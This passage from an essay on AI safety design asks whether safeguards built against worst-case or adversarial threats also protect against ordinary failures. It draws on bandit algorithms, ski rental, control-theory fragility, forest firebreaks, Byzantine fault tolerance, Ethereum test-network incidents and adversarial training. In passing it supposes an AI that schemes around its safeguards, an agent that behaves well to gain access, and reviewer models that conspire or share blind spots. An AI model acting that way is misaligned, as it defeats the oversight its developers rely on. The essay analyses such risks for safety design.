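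The adversarial guarantee comes from the same mechanism, as Lee and Orabona show in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (2025). Their analysis bounds the regret by the sum of 16√p/√t over all rounds t and all inferior machines, where p is the probability of playing that machine in round t. This sum is at most 32√((K−1)T), whatever the adversary does.

In a random environment, the regret is also exactly the sum of Δp. Since any number equals twice itself minus itself, the regret is at most the sum of

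32√p/√t − Δp,

and no value of p can make this expression larger than 256/(Δt). Adding up over the rounds gives at most 256(1 + log T)/Δ for each inferior machine. Lee and Orabona didn't try to make the constants small, but the proof explains why the algorithm needn't know which environment it faces. The worst-case bound itself shrinks when the algorithm has reason to avoid the bad machines.

Zimmert and Seldin's bounds have tighter constants. For two machines with Δ = 0.1, the basic version of their algorithm guarantees a regret of at most about 570 over 10,000 rounds against an adversary and about 540 in a random environment, so the guarantee is only slightly better without an adversary. Over 100 million rounds, the guarantees are about 57,000 against an adversary and 950 in a random environment.

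Both guarantees require losses within a known range. The logarithmic guarantee also requires a unique best machine, although Zimmert and Seldin's experiments suggest that this requirement is only a limitation of the proof. The losses don't have to be perfectly random. If an opponent can tamper with them by a limited total amount, the logarithmic guarantee weakens gradually as the tampering increases.

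All this reduces performance only modestly. With a refined way of estimating losses, the algorithm's guarantee in hard random environments is within a factor of two of the theoretical limit over long runs. In Zimmert and Seldin's random tests, the algorithm did slightly worse than Thompson sampling and much better than the other algorithms they tried. This is the most hopeful result so far for an AI developer, because it means that protecting against an adversary needn't reduce performance much, even when nobody knows whether there is one.

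### Renting or buying skis

Planning for the worst can be thought of as relying on a forecast that the worst will happen. *On the Regret of H∞ Control* (Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros, 2022) compares the disturbance a machine actually meets with the worst-case disturbance that an H∞ controller prepares for. The controller's regret is how much worse it performs than a clairvoyant controller, which knows the disturbance in advance. If g is the size of the difference between the actual and worst-case disturbances, the regret is at most k₁g + k₂g², where k₁ and k₂ depend on the machine. In the worst case, g is zero and the controller does as well as the clairvoyant one. The bound grows as the disturbance departs from the worst case, including when it becomes milder.

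They also analyzed a controller that trusts a forecast of the disturbances. Its regret is at most a constant times the square of the forecast error, and for errors of the same size, its bound is lower than the H∞ bound. Both bounds are upper limits, so they don't prove that a large error always causes high regret. But they suggest that extreme pessimism is a poor forecast to rely on when a better one is available.

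The *ski-rental problem* shows how much a decision-maker can gain by trusting a forecast, and how much they can lose if it is wrong. Suppose skis cost 1 a day to rent and 100 to buy, and nobody knows how long the season will last. A skier who knew the length would rent throughout a season shorter than 100 days and buy at the start of a longer one. Without a forecast, a sensible rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. The skier then pays at most 199 when the best choice would have cost 100, so the total is always less than twice the ideal.

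Now add a forecast of the length of the season and a number k between 0 and 1, where a smaller k means more trust. Manish Purohit, Zoya Svitkina and Ravi Kumar proposed this rule in 2018:

- if the forecast is for at least 100 days, buy on day 100k
- if the forecast is for fewer, keep renting and buy only on day 100/k.

If k = 0.2 and the forecast is for a long season, the skier buys on day 20, having paid 19 in rent, for a total of 119. If the forecast is right, the skier has paid 1.19 times the ideal cost of 100. If it is wrong and the snow melts at the end of day 20, the ideal cost was 20, and the skier has paid nearly 6 times that.

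A forecast of a short season can go wrong as well. If it is right, the skier rents throughout and pays the ideal amount. If the season never seems to end, the skier buys on day 500 and pays 599 instead of 100. In general the skier pays at most 1 + k times the ideal cost if the forecast is right and at most 1 + 1/k times if it is wrong:

| Trust parameter k | Cost ratio if the forecast is right | Cost ratio if it is wrong |
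|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

With k = 1, the skier ignores the forecast and buys on day 100. As k approaches zero, the skier comes closer to following the forecast completely, and the possible loss from a wrong forecast grows without limit.

No deterministic rule can avoid this tradeoff. To see why, let b be the price of the skis and treat time as continuous. Suppose a rule guarantees a ratio of at most 1 + k, with k below 1, whenever the forecast is right.

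1. Give the rule a forecast of an extremely long season. It must buy at some time s, because renting throughout would break the promise if the forecast were right.
2. If the season really is that long, the skier pays s + b and the ideal cost is b. To keep the promise, s can be at most kb.
3. Now end the season immediately after the purchase. The skier has still paid s + b, but the ideal cost is only s. The ratio is 1 + b/s, which is at least 1 + 1/k.

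Choosing the day of purchase at random helps, because nobody can then time the season to end just after it. With expensive skis, a randomized rule can achieve an expected ratio of λ/(1 − e^−λ) if the forecast is right and 1/(1 − e^−λ) if it is wrong, for any trust parameter λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, these ratios are about 1.27 and 2.54. A rule without randomness that guaranteed 1.27 for a right forecast could have a ratio of 4.7 for a wrong one. Alexander Wei and Fred Zhang proved in 2020 that no randomized rule can improve on this tradeoff between the two ratios, so randomness reduces the tradeoff but does not remove it.

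### When one design can do both

The gambler can do well in both environments mainly because a bad play loses at most 1 and provides evidence that improves the next choice. But the skier's purchase is final, and on the day of purchase, a season that will end that evening looks exactly like one that will last for months. If the shop gave full refunds, the skier could buy on the first day and lose nothing in either case.

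In a variant of the bandit problem called pure exploration, the gambler tries machines and then names one as the best. The gambler is judged only on that answer, regardless of any losses along the way. Zimmert and Seldin cite a proof by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues that no algorithm can achieve the optimal rates for both random and adversarial environments in this variant.

Whether the adversary reacts also matters. Tsallis-INF's guarantee compares the gambler with the machine that has the lowest *expected* total loss. A stricter measure compares the gambler with the machine that turned out best in each particular run. The two measures are the same if the adversary fixes all the losses in advance, but they can differ if it responds to the gambler's choices. Peter Auer and Chao-Kai Chiang proved that no algorithm with the optimal regret in random environments can also have the optimal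 regret, on the stricter measure, against an adversary that responds. This matters for AI because a system that searches for ways around its safeguards would respond to what they do.

Some of the contrast, though, comes from what people count as success. Researchers call Tsallis-INF optimal in both environments because its regret grows at the right rate, ignoring constant factors. Its adversarial guarantee is within a factor of 15 of the theoretical limit. By that standard, the ski rule with k = 0.5 would also count as a success, since it is never worse than three times the ideal. Sabag and colleagues' helicopter fares badly because they compare actual costs, and a designer would want to avoid a constant factor of 66.

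H2 control by definition has the lowest possible average cost in random noise, so any controller with a lower peak must have a higher average cost unless it ties with H2, which is unusual. The size of the increase depends on the machine. For the regret-optimal design, it ranged from 6% to a factor of 66 in the tests above. Nobody could have calculated those figures from the worst-case guarantee.

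A company deciding how much freedom to give a coding agent may face either kind of problem. If the agent does thousands of small tasks and people can restore any file it damages, the company can use its record to decide whether to relax or tighten the checks, as the gambler does. Giving the agent access to the only copy of a customer database is more like buying the skis. One mistake could outweigh everything the company saved by trusting it, and a good record on small tasks is weaker evidence if the agent might be behaving well to get that access.

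## Designs that withstand the planned threat and fail under others

An H∞ controller keeps its guarantee under mild disturbances because its threat model contains every disturbance of finite energy. But a mild change can still lie outside the threat model. If a motor is slightly weaker than the designer assumed, the disturbance w_t is the same as before but the matrix B is different. The membership condition then fails, however small the change is, and a bound that holds for the old B may not hold for the new one.

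### A controller that fails when its motor weakens slightly

Lee Keel and Shankar Bhattacharyya started a long argument about this among control engineers. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, gave examples of optimal and robust controllers that lose control of the machine after tiny changes in their own coefficients. The first example uses a machine from a textbook, described by

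G(s) = (s − 1) / (s² − s − 2).

In this notation, s stands for taking a rate of change. The roots of the denominator, 2 and −1, determine how the machine moves when nobody controls it. The root of 2 means that a deviation grows like e^(2t), so the machine falls over on its own, like a broom balanced on a hand. Adding a controller K(s) = n(s)/d(s) replaces these roots with the solutions of

(s² − s − 2) d(s) + k (s − 1) n(s) = 0,

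where k is the *gain*, the actual strength of the controller's effect as a multiple of what the designer assumed. The system is stable if every solution has a negative real part.

A simple controller for this machine is K(s) = (12s + 12)/(s − 7). The equation becomes

s³ + (12k − 8)s² + 5s + (14 − 12k) = 0.

All roots of a cubic s³ + as² + bs + c have negative real parts when a, b and c are positive and ab is greater than c. Here this requires k to be between 0.75 and about 1.17. If the correction is too weak, the machine falls, and if it is too strong, it drives the machine off course.

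Keel and Bhattacharyya's controller is instead designed to raise the upper limit on k as far as possible. The constant term of its equation is 135,252 − 38,582k, which stays positive until k reaches about 3.5, so the machine would stay up even if the motor were three times as strong as expected. But the lower limit is 0.9992, so the machine falls over if the motor loses 0.08% of its strength. It also falls over if a delay shifts the control signal by 0.17 of a degree.

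In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Mäkilä objected that engineers already knew about the problem, that the examples were poor, and that optimising for a different criterion or implementing the controller differently would fix it. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed with all three objections. Mäkilä later found that Keel and Bhattacharyya had miscalculated the controller in their first example.

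*Fragility problem revisited* (Moreira and Basilio, 2007) showed that the original measure of fragility was far too pessimistic. Keel and Bhattacharyya had treated the coefficients as one long vector, found the shortest change that made the system unstable, and divided its length by the length of the whole vector. This ratio is misleading when the coefficients differ greatly in size. In a magnetic suspension example, the shortest such change is about 1,180, almost all of it in a coefficient of 1,468, which has to change by 80%. But the largest coefficient is about 8 × 10¹⁷, so dividing by the length of the whole vector makes the change look vanishingly small.

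Moreira and Basilio asked instead by what percentage all the coefficients could vary at once, each in any direction, without making the system unstable:

| Controller | Tolerated change, original measure | Tolerated change, corrected measure |
|---|---:|---:|
| First example, as published | 0.00002% | 0.0377% |
| First example, recalculated | 0.00009% | 0.14% |
| Third example | 1.16% | 4.34% |
| Magnetic suspension | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³% | 6.58% |

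The magnetic suspension controller is not fragile in any ordinary sense, but the controller in the first example still is, even after the recalculation, because its lower limit on k is 0.9965. Moreira and Basilio blame the criterion, because raising the upper limit for this machine moves the lower limit towards 1 and the criterion doesn't penalise that. They then solved a different H∞ problem for the same machine, which limits how much the loop can amplify a disturbance at any frequency. The resulting controller tolerates any k from 0.75 to 1.50, and its coefficients can vary by 14.2%. It also does better on every measure than a controller that Keel and Bhattacharyya had chosen without optimising anything, to show how much less fragile such a controller could be.

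The episode is poor evidence that worst-case design makes controllers fragile, because Keel and Bhattacharyya's examples included H2 controllers, which minimize an average. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that a guarantee against a large change covers a small one. The designer asked for protection against a rise in gain and got it, up to a factor of 3.5. A fall of 0.4%, which was never in the threat model, makes the machine fall over.

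Adding it to the threat model also removed most of the protection against a rising gain, which fell from 3.5 to 1.5 in the better controller.

### Bode's integral

Engineers can sometimes calculate in advance what protection in one place will cost in another. The *sensitivity* |S(jω)| is the factor by which a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. If it is ½, the controller halves the disturbance, and if it is 2, the controller makes the disturbance twice as bad as it would have been with no controller. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found that

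∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pᵢ),

where the pᵢ are the machine's unstable roots, such as the 2 above. (The formula holds for linear systems with one input and one output whose response fades quickly enough at high frequencies.)

For a machine that is stable by itself, the right-hand side is zero. The logarithm is −0.69 where the controller halves disturbances and +0.69 where it doubles them, so halving disturbances across one band of frequencies requires doubling them across an equally wide band, or amplifying them less across a wider one. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing down on a waterbed in one place raises the surface elsewhere. For an unstable machine, the right-hand side is positive, so the amplification must outweigh the suppression.

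Motors and sensors respond too slowly above some frequency, so the controller has to do its amplifying below that frequency. A designer therefore can't spread the amplification over very high frequencies until it is too thin to notice.

Gunter Stein of Honeywell used the integral in a 1989 lecture, published as *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), to explain the troubles of the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Stein's estimate needs three numbers, all in radians per second: the unstable root p, the frequency Ω₁ up to which the aircraft should suppress disturbances well, and the highest frequency Ωₐ at which the hardware still does what the controller wants. Suppose the sensitivity rises in a straight line to a peak M at Ω₁, stays there until Ωₐ and equals 1 afterwards. Then the integral gives

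Ω₁(ln M − 1) + (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln M = πp,

so

M = exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ).

For the X-29, p was 6, Ω₁ was 3 and Ωₐ was 40, which makes the peak, M, about 1.73. A stable aircraft with the same hardware would have a peak of 1.08. Designing the X-29 for good performance up to 10 radians per second would have raised its peak to 2.06.

A high peak leaves little room for errors in the designer's model of the aircraft, such as a wrong mass or an unexpected delay. Military specifications required a phase margin of 45 degrees, meaning that the phase of the control signal could shift by that much before the aircraft became unstable. A peak below 1.31 would guarantee that margin, while a peak of 1.73 guarantees only about 34 degrees. Stein recalled that the design teams had argued for years about what the others were doing wrong, when a back-of-the-envelope calculation would have shown that the aircraft was going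 to be marginal.

NASA engineer Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, later confirmed the integral numerically on a detailed model of the X-29 but found that Stein had misidentified what limits the aircraft's usable frequency to 40 radians per second. Stein had attributed the limit to the flexing of the airframe and the speed of the flight computer. The main limit was a slow actuator, and part of the control law compensated for it, raising the usable frequency from about 25 to 40. So Ωₐ depends on the controller as well as the hardware.

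The detailed models were also less robust than the estimate suggests. One had a p of 5.12 and a peak of 2.7, whereas Stein's numbers give a peak of 1.6 for that p. Grauer then tried the method on the X-59, a supersonic aircraft with a quiet boom. The X-59 is about half as unstable as the X-29, but its airframe starts to flex at about half the frequency, so it is not much easier to control. Estimates based on the hardware alone were too optimistic, but direct checks found the X-59's margins adequate. Grauer concludes that the simple analysis gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits.

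The integral is a theorem that applies to both worst-case and average-case controllers. It helps explain why a controller that suppresses slow gusts very well may amplify a fast vibration that isn't in the specification, even one much weaker than the gusts. A designer who looks only at the planned disturbances could miss this. Minimizing the peak over all frequencies prevents a hidden spike but cannot remove the amplification, which is why engineers could not fix the X-29's margins with more effort.

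### A forest with well-placed firebreaks

Jean Carlson, a physicist, and John Doyle, who co-wrote the textbook from which Keel and Bhattacharyya took their machine, think something like this happens far beyond control engineering. *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, their paper, illustrates it with a model forest on a 32-by-32 grid. Each cell holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands somewhere, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The forester harvests what is left. Sparks are much more likely in some parts of the forest than in others, and the forester knows the probabilities.

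One way to plan the forest is to plant trees one at a time, always in the cell that most increases the expected harvest. Firebreaks form even though the method doesn't include a rule for them, and more than 90% of the cells can end up with a surviving tree. The breaks are closer together where sparks are more common.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out how far apart. They treat the forest as continuous. Let p be the density of sparks at some place, s the area of the patch around it, and c a constant that reflects the cost of clearing a firebreak. Each unit of forest there adds ps to the expected fire damage and 2c/√s to the cost of firebreaks. The total is lowest when

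p = c/s^(3/2), or s = (c/p)^(2/3).

Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, patches should therefore be 100 times as large.

This forest is vulnerable to changes in where sparks fall and to flaws in its design. If sparks start landing evenly, a 100-acre patch is 100 times as likely to catch fire as a one-acre patch, and it loses 100 times as much when it does. A forest planted at random yields much less, but its fires are equally large on average wherever the sparks fall. A flaw as small as a single tree growing in a firebreak can join two patches, so that a fire in either burns both.

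Carlson and Doyle call this *highly optimized tolerance*. They argue that systems tuned for high performance, whether by people or evolution, handle the uncertainties they were tuned for but are extremely sensitive to others. They see the same pattern in computer networks, which keep working when a router fails but are vulnerable to bugs in their software. In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), they make the stronger claim that robustness and fragility are inevitably intertwined.

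The model is weak evidence against worst-case safeguards because its forester maximises the *average* harvest and does no worst-case planning. A forester who feared an arsonist would make every patch the same size, because the arsonist would light the largest one. Such a forest would have too many firebreaks in the wet areas, an inefficiency typical of robust designs, but it would hold up equally well if the sparks moved. The adversarial design therefore transfers to a change in where fires start, while the average-case design does not. A tree in a firebreak would still join two patches, though, because the forester planned for an arsonist who chooses where to start a fire, not one who plants trees.

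Newman and colleagues studied foresters between these extremes, who care more about large losses than small ones. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, a forester who maximises the average harvest gets 90.4% of the forest, a risk-averse one 90.0%, and a very risk-averse one 88.8%. Both risk-averse foresters avoid the largest fires. Newman and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that their forests would also suffer less from gaps in firebreaks and from shifted sparks, because their largest patches are smaller. They add that caution could reduce the harvest more in other models.

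The model also fits real forest fires only loosely. In Newman and colleagues' solution, fires at least ten times as large are about 32 times as rare, but among real forest fires they are only about three times as rare. *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (2000) does report excellent agreement between a related model and forest fire data. Carlson and Doyle stress that the grid represents no specific system, and note that a forester can protect against flaws by accepting a lower harvest. The grid is good evidence that tuning a design to one set of conditions can make it fragile in others, but weak evidence that this has to happen.

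### Machines that may do anything

An important service, such as a bank's ledger, can run on several machines so that it survives the failure of some of them. A machine has a *crash fault* if it stops. It has a *Byzantine fault* if it behaves in any way at all, including sending false messages, sending conflicting messages to different machines and coordinating with other faulty machines. Because the Byzantine threat model also covers every ordinary malfunction, it seems like an ideal case for the monotonicity assumption.

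Protection against lying takes more machines. According to the University of Utah's *CS6963 Distributed Systems*, a set of lecture notes, a service needs 2f + 1 machines to survive f crashes and 3f + 1 to survive f Byzantine faults. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain the larger number as follows, for a service with n machines:

1. Up to f machines may never answer, so the service has to be able to proceed after hearing from n − f.
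2. The silent machines may be honest and merely slow. In that case all f faulty machines could be among those that answered.
3. The honest answers, of which there are at least n − 2f, must outnumber the f false ones. So n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f.

Machines that fail only by crashing never give false answers. If up to f of n machines can crash, any two groups of n − f machines therefore need to share only one member to ensure that neither group misses what the other decided. This requires only n > 2f.

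Castro and Liskov's protocol was the first practical one for networks like the Internet, where messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. If at most f machines are faulty, a client can accept a result once f + 1 machines have sent it, because at least one of them must be working correctly. The file system they built with the protocol was only 3% slower than a standard one with no extra copies. The guarantee covers a machine with a faulty memory chip just as it covers one that an attacker has taken over.

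Castro and Liskov's protocol assumes that a faulty machine may do anything, but also that at most f machines are faulty. With seven machines, it tolerates two faults of any kind, while a crash protocol on the same machines tolerates three crashes. If a power cut stops three machines, the crash protocol continues on the remaining four. Castro and Liskov's protocol halts because it needs five machines to commit each request. It gives no wrong answers, but customers who need the service would have been better off with the crash protocol, even though that protocol isn't designed to withstand malicious machines.

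A software bug can be worse, because every machine that runs the same program has it. A system of 301 machines can tolerate 100 faulty ones, but if all 301 run a program that mishandles leap years, they will all be wrong on the same day. Castro and Liskov's guarantee in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* assumes that machines fail independently. They say that keeping failures independent under attack requires giving each machine a different implementation of the service, a different operating system, a different root password and a different administrator. These precautions also make accidental failures less likely to be shared. But muratbuffalo (2020) points out in a blog post on the paper that developers who write separate versions of a program tend to make similar mistakes.

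Holesky, a test network for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, failed this way on 24 February 2025. Machines called validators vote on each new block of transactions, and the system tolerates malicious validators as long as they have less than a third of the votes. Validators check blocks using programs written by separate teams. After an upgrade, three of these programs, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address for the contract that handles deposits, and all three accepted an invalid block. So many validators used them that a supermajority voted for the block, according to Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident*. Blockworks' *Holesky hiccup tests Ethereum's resilience* reports that two other programs, Erigon and Reth, rejected it.

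Developers found the wrong address within an hour and quickly corrected it. This didn't repair the network, because its software follows the chain with the most votes, and most votes were already on the wrong chain. The network finalised no transactions for a long time. Sigma Prime, which develops Lighthouse, a program that handles the voting, saw its disk use grow from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte. Its developers had to add an option for operators to make Lighthouse ignore a particular block.

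Nine days later the same upgrade caused trouble on another test network, Sepolia, but this time every program worked as specified. Van der Wijden (2025), in *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap*, explains that Sepolia's deposit contract issued a second notice with each deposit, recording the transfer of a token. The specification required programs to report an error if the contract issued anything except the expected deposit notice. All of them reported the error, and many blocks came out empty. Having separate teams write the programs could not prevent this, because they all worked from the same specification.

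Nobody lost real money, because both networks exist for testing. The Ethereum Foundation's *Sepolia Pectra incident* (2025) says that validators restored normal service the same day and that the fault could not occur on the main network. Developers also said that the Holesky fault could not occur there. The two incidents are therefore little guide to how often shared faults bring down such systems, but they show how easily an ordinary mistake can make more machines faulty than the design allows.

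### Applying this to AI

None of these examples involves AI, but they refute the general claim that a safeguard against a severe threat covers every milder one, since one counterexample is enough. They don't show how often an AI safeguard will fail in this way, or that protecting against a scheming AI must weaken protection against accidents. Bode's integral is a law about linear feedback loops and does not apply to sandboxes or human approval. The better H∞ controller and the arsonist's forest both show that a wider threat model can fix the problem, though with a tradeoff.

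The problem of shared faults carries over most directly to weaker, non-adversarial systems. Suppose a developer has three copies of a model review each command that a coding agent wants to run, and blocks the command if any copy objects. Each copy misses 5% of the dangerous commands. If the misses are independent, all three copies miss one dangerous command in 8,000. If the copies miss the same commands because they had the same training, all three miss one in 20, and adding more copies does not lower that rate.

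A developer who feared that the copies would conspire might replace two of them with models from other companies. This should also help against honest mistakes, but the gain could be small. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If the developer also gives all three reviewers the same incomplete list of dangerous commands, they may all approve a command that is missing from it. The Ethereum programs similarly all followed the same specification.

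Developers can look for such gaps before relying on a worst-case guarantee. For a coding agent, they could list ordinary changes, such as a full disk, a renamed folder or a tool that returns an unfamiliar error, and check whether the analysis covers each one. An analysis that allows for any output from the agent may still assume that the disk has room for the log that reviewers read. If a change is outside the threat model, the developers have to test it separately or repeat the analysis with it included, even if the change is small.

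## Adversarial training and safety filters on everyday inputs

Researchers have measured how image classifiers and chatbots with worst-case defences perform when nobody is attacking them. The adversary in this work is a person who chooses the inputs, not the AI system. An attacker might alter a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it, or word a request so that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer. This evidence can't establish how a scheming AI would respond to its safeguards, because an image classifier doesn't search for ways around them. Researchers can still use it to test the monotonicity assumption, which is supposed to hold for any safeguard and any threat model. The evidence on chatbot filters applies directly, since companies already use these filters as safeguards and people with harmless questions already encounter them.

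### Training on the worst small change

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a network a low average loss L, a measure of its errors, over many labelled pictures. *Adversarial training* replaces each picture with the worst version of it that an attacker could make. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the goal as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)],

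where x is a picture, y is its label, δ is a change to the picture and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Researchers often let Δ contain every change that moves each color value by at most 4 or 8 steps on a scale of 255, which people barely notice. Training alternates between two steps: a program searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most, and gradient descent then adjusts the network to lower the loss on the changed picture.

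The method assumes the worst about the change but takes an ordinary average over pictures. Since δ can be zero, the threat model includes the untouched picture. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered pictures that a classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right until an attacker makes a small change. Error under attack is the sum of the two, so a classifier is always at least as accurate on unaltered pictures as on attacked ones. A worst-case bound on its error under attack therefore also holds for unaltered pictures, but a different classifier might have done much better on them.

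### A rule that is right 95% of the time

Tsipras and colleagues invented a simple task in which this must happen. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature, always +1 or −1, matches the class 95% of the time. Each of 100 weak features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.3 for class +1 or −0.3 for class −1.

A single weak feature predicts the right class 62% of the time. The average of all 100 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations from the mean in the wrong direction. A rule that uses the sign of the average is therefore right 99.87% of the time.

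If an attacker can shift every feature by 0.6, the mean of the average moves from 0.3 to −0.3 for class +1, and the other way for class −1, so the averaging rule is right only 0.13% of the time. The same shift cannot change the sign of the strong feature, so a rule that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attacker. When there is no attack, however, it makes nearly 40 times as many mistakes as the averaging rule.

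Tsipras and colleagues proved that no rule avoids this problem. A rule that is wrong on a share e of untouched examples can be right on at most 19e of attacked ones, so a rule with 99% accuracy on untouched examples has at most 19% accuracy under attack. This is because an attacked example with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an untouched example of the opposite class with a misleading one. Any rule gives both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. The factor of 19 is 95/5, because the strong feature is correct in 95% of attacked examples and misleading in 5% of untouched ones. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself.

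The tradeoff depends heavily on how strong the attacker is. If the largest possible shift were 0.1, the average would still be right 97.7% of the time under attack. It would beat the strong feature in both situations, so there would be no tradeoff. The attacker's strength also matters in recent theory about more realistic networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that, in a common type of image network, adversarial training can preserve accuracy on new, untouched data if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the attacker's changes.

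The toy task also assumes that no rule is both accurate and robust. This may not be true of photographs, because people can recognize most attacked pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) put human accuracy on one set of attacked pictures at about 90%, and attributed the remaining errors to attacks that changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. It estimated that matching people by scaling up the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips.

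### The loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures

Papers on adversarial training usually report how accurate the new classifier is with and without an attack, but not how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that comparison for 186 published classifiers, and the table shows the averages. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories. The last column compares each classifier with an ordinarily trained one of the same design, or of a closely related design if nobody had published a figure for the same design.

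| Test and attacker's limit | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on untouched pictures | Loss compared with ordinary training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, each color value by 8 steps | 53.4% | 87.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 76.4% | 91.8% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, each color value by 8 steps | 32.1% | 66.6% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, each color value by 4 steps | 46.7% | 73.1% | 8.5 points |

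On the first test, robust classifiers mislabel about 12% of unaltered images, while ordinary networks of the same design mislabel about 5%. An organization that expects no attacks would more than double its errors by using the robust classifiers, with no benefit in return.

These averages include weak classifiers from as early as 2018, so they exaggerate how much accuracy a developer would lose today. But even the ten most robust ImageNet classifiers were 4.6 points less accurate on untouched pictures than the median ordinary classifier trained without extra data, and 13 points less accurate than the best one. For ImageNet, Bunzel also used accuracy figures for ordinary networks trained with an older recipe when an improved one was available, which makes the loss look smaller. The robust classifier was more accurate in only two of the matched comparisons, each time by about 0.4 points.

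The tradeoff has shrunk since 2018 but remains. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still describes it as hard to handle and lists several partial remedies, such as adding unlabelled pictures or giving more weight to pictures the network gets wrong.

### When the picture changes by itself

Fog or a different camera can change many pixels by far more than the attacker's limit, so pictures changed this much don't meet the membership condition. Adversarial training might still help with them, but only experiments can show whether it does.

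In the largest early experiment of this kind, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They used two measures. *Effective robustness* is how far a classifier's accuracy on changed pictures exceeds what its standard test accuracy predicts. *Relative robustness* is how far it exceeds the accuracy of the same network without the special training. The difference matters because a classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% seems more robust than one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%, but it makes more mistakes on the changed pictures.

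People can barely see the difference between neighboring video frames, which makes it the natural change most like an attacker's small one. Taori and colleagues scored each classifier on the worst frame among about 20 neighbors, using two collections of videos. Adversarially trained classifiers were more consistent from frame to frame, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But their relative robustness, measured for one standard network design, was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so someone labelling videos would still have done better with the ordinary network.

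On a fresh set of photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet test, resistance to attacks was almost unrelated to effective robustness, with a correlation of −0.05. Robustness to artificial blur, noise and weather was only slightly more correlated, at 0.24. But on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other depictions of objects, one adversarially trained classifier did 5.7 points better than its ordinary version. Only training on more varied data helped with several kinds of natural change, and those gains were small and inconsistent.

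Adversarial training helped more clearly in a later study. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings that focused on individual birds and tested them on recordings of whole soundscapes, made with different microphones and containing background noise and overlapping calls. Adversarial training raised the average score on unattacked recordings by up to 10.5% in relative terms, so a score of 0.40 would become about 0.44. The ordinary networks used for comparison were trained with the same data augmentation, so the gain came from the adversarial part of the training.

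Researchers initially hoped that networks would see the world more as people do if they learned to ignore changes that people ignore. Tsipras and colleagues found signs of this in what their robust networks responded to. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), which studied four robust ImageNet classifiers and 17 others, found that robustness doesn't guarantee that a network categorizes things as people do.

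### A robot that follows its operator

A few points of accuracy may matter either more or less in a machine that moves. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues built a wheeled robot that follows its operator at a distance of about a meter. One network controls its movements using laser distance measurements, and another detects hand gestures that switch the following on and off.

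The researchers wanted to guarantee that the robot would never choose to drive forward when something was within 20 centimeters in front of it. They used a form of adversarial training that proves this for every laser reading in a specified set, and they enlarged the set at each of three safety levels. For example, level 1 requires three neighboring laser beams to detect the obstacle, while level 2 requires only one.

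| Safety level | Correct movements on recorded test data | Scenarios completed by the robot |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network completed every scenario, including a narrow hallway and a path around boxes, but an attacker who could alter its laser readings could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimeters ahead. The other networks were provably immune to this attack, but the strictest one was useless. At levels 1 and 2, failures happened only while the robot was moving forward, in situations close to those where the guarantee rules out forward motion. The guarantee covered ordinary use, but it didn't include following the operator, which was the robot's purpose.

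The gesture network's results were less discouraging. It misread two gestures in the seven scenarios both with ordinary training and with protection against changes of one brightness step. With protection against two steps, it misread 18. The test was small and used only one robot, but it suggests that accuracy can drop suddenly as the protection is extended to larger changes.

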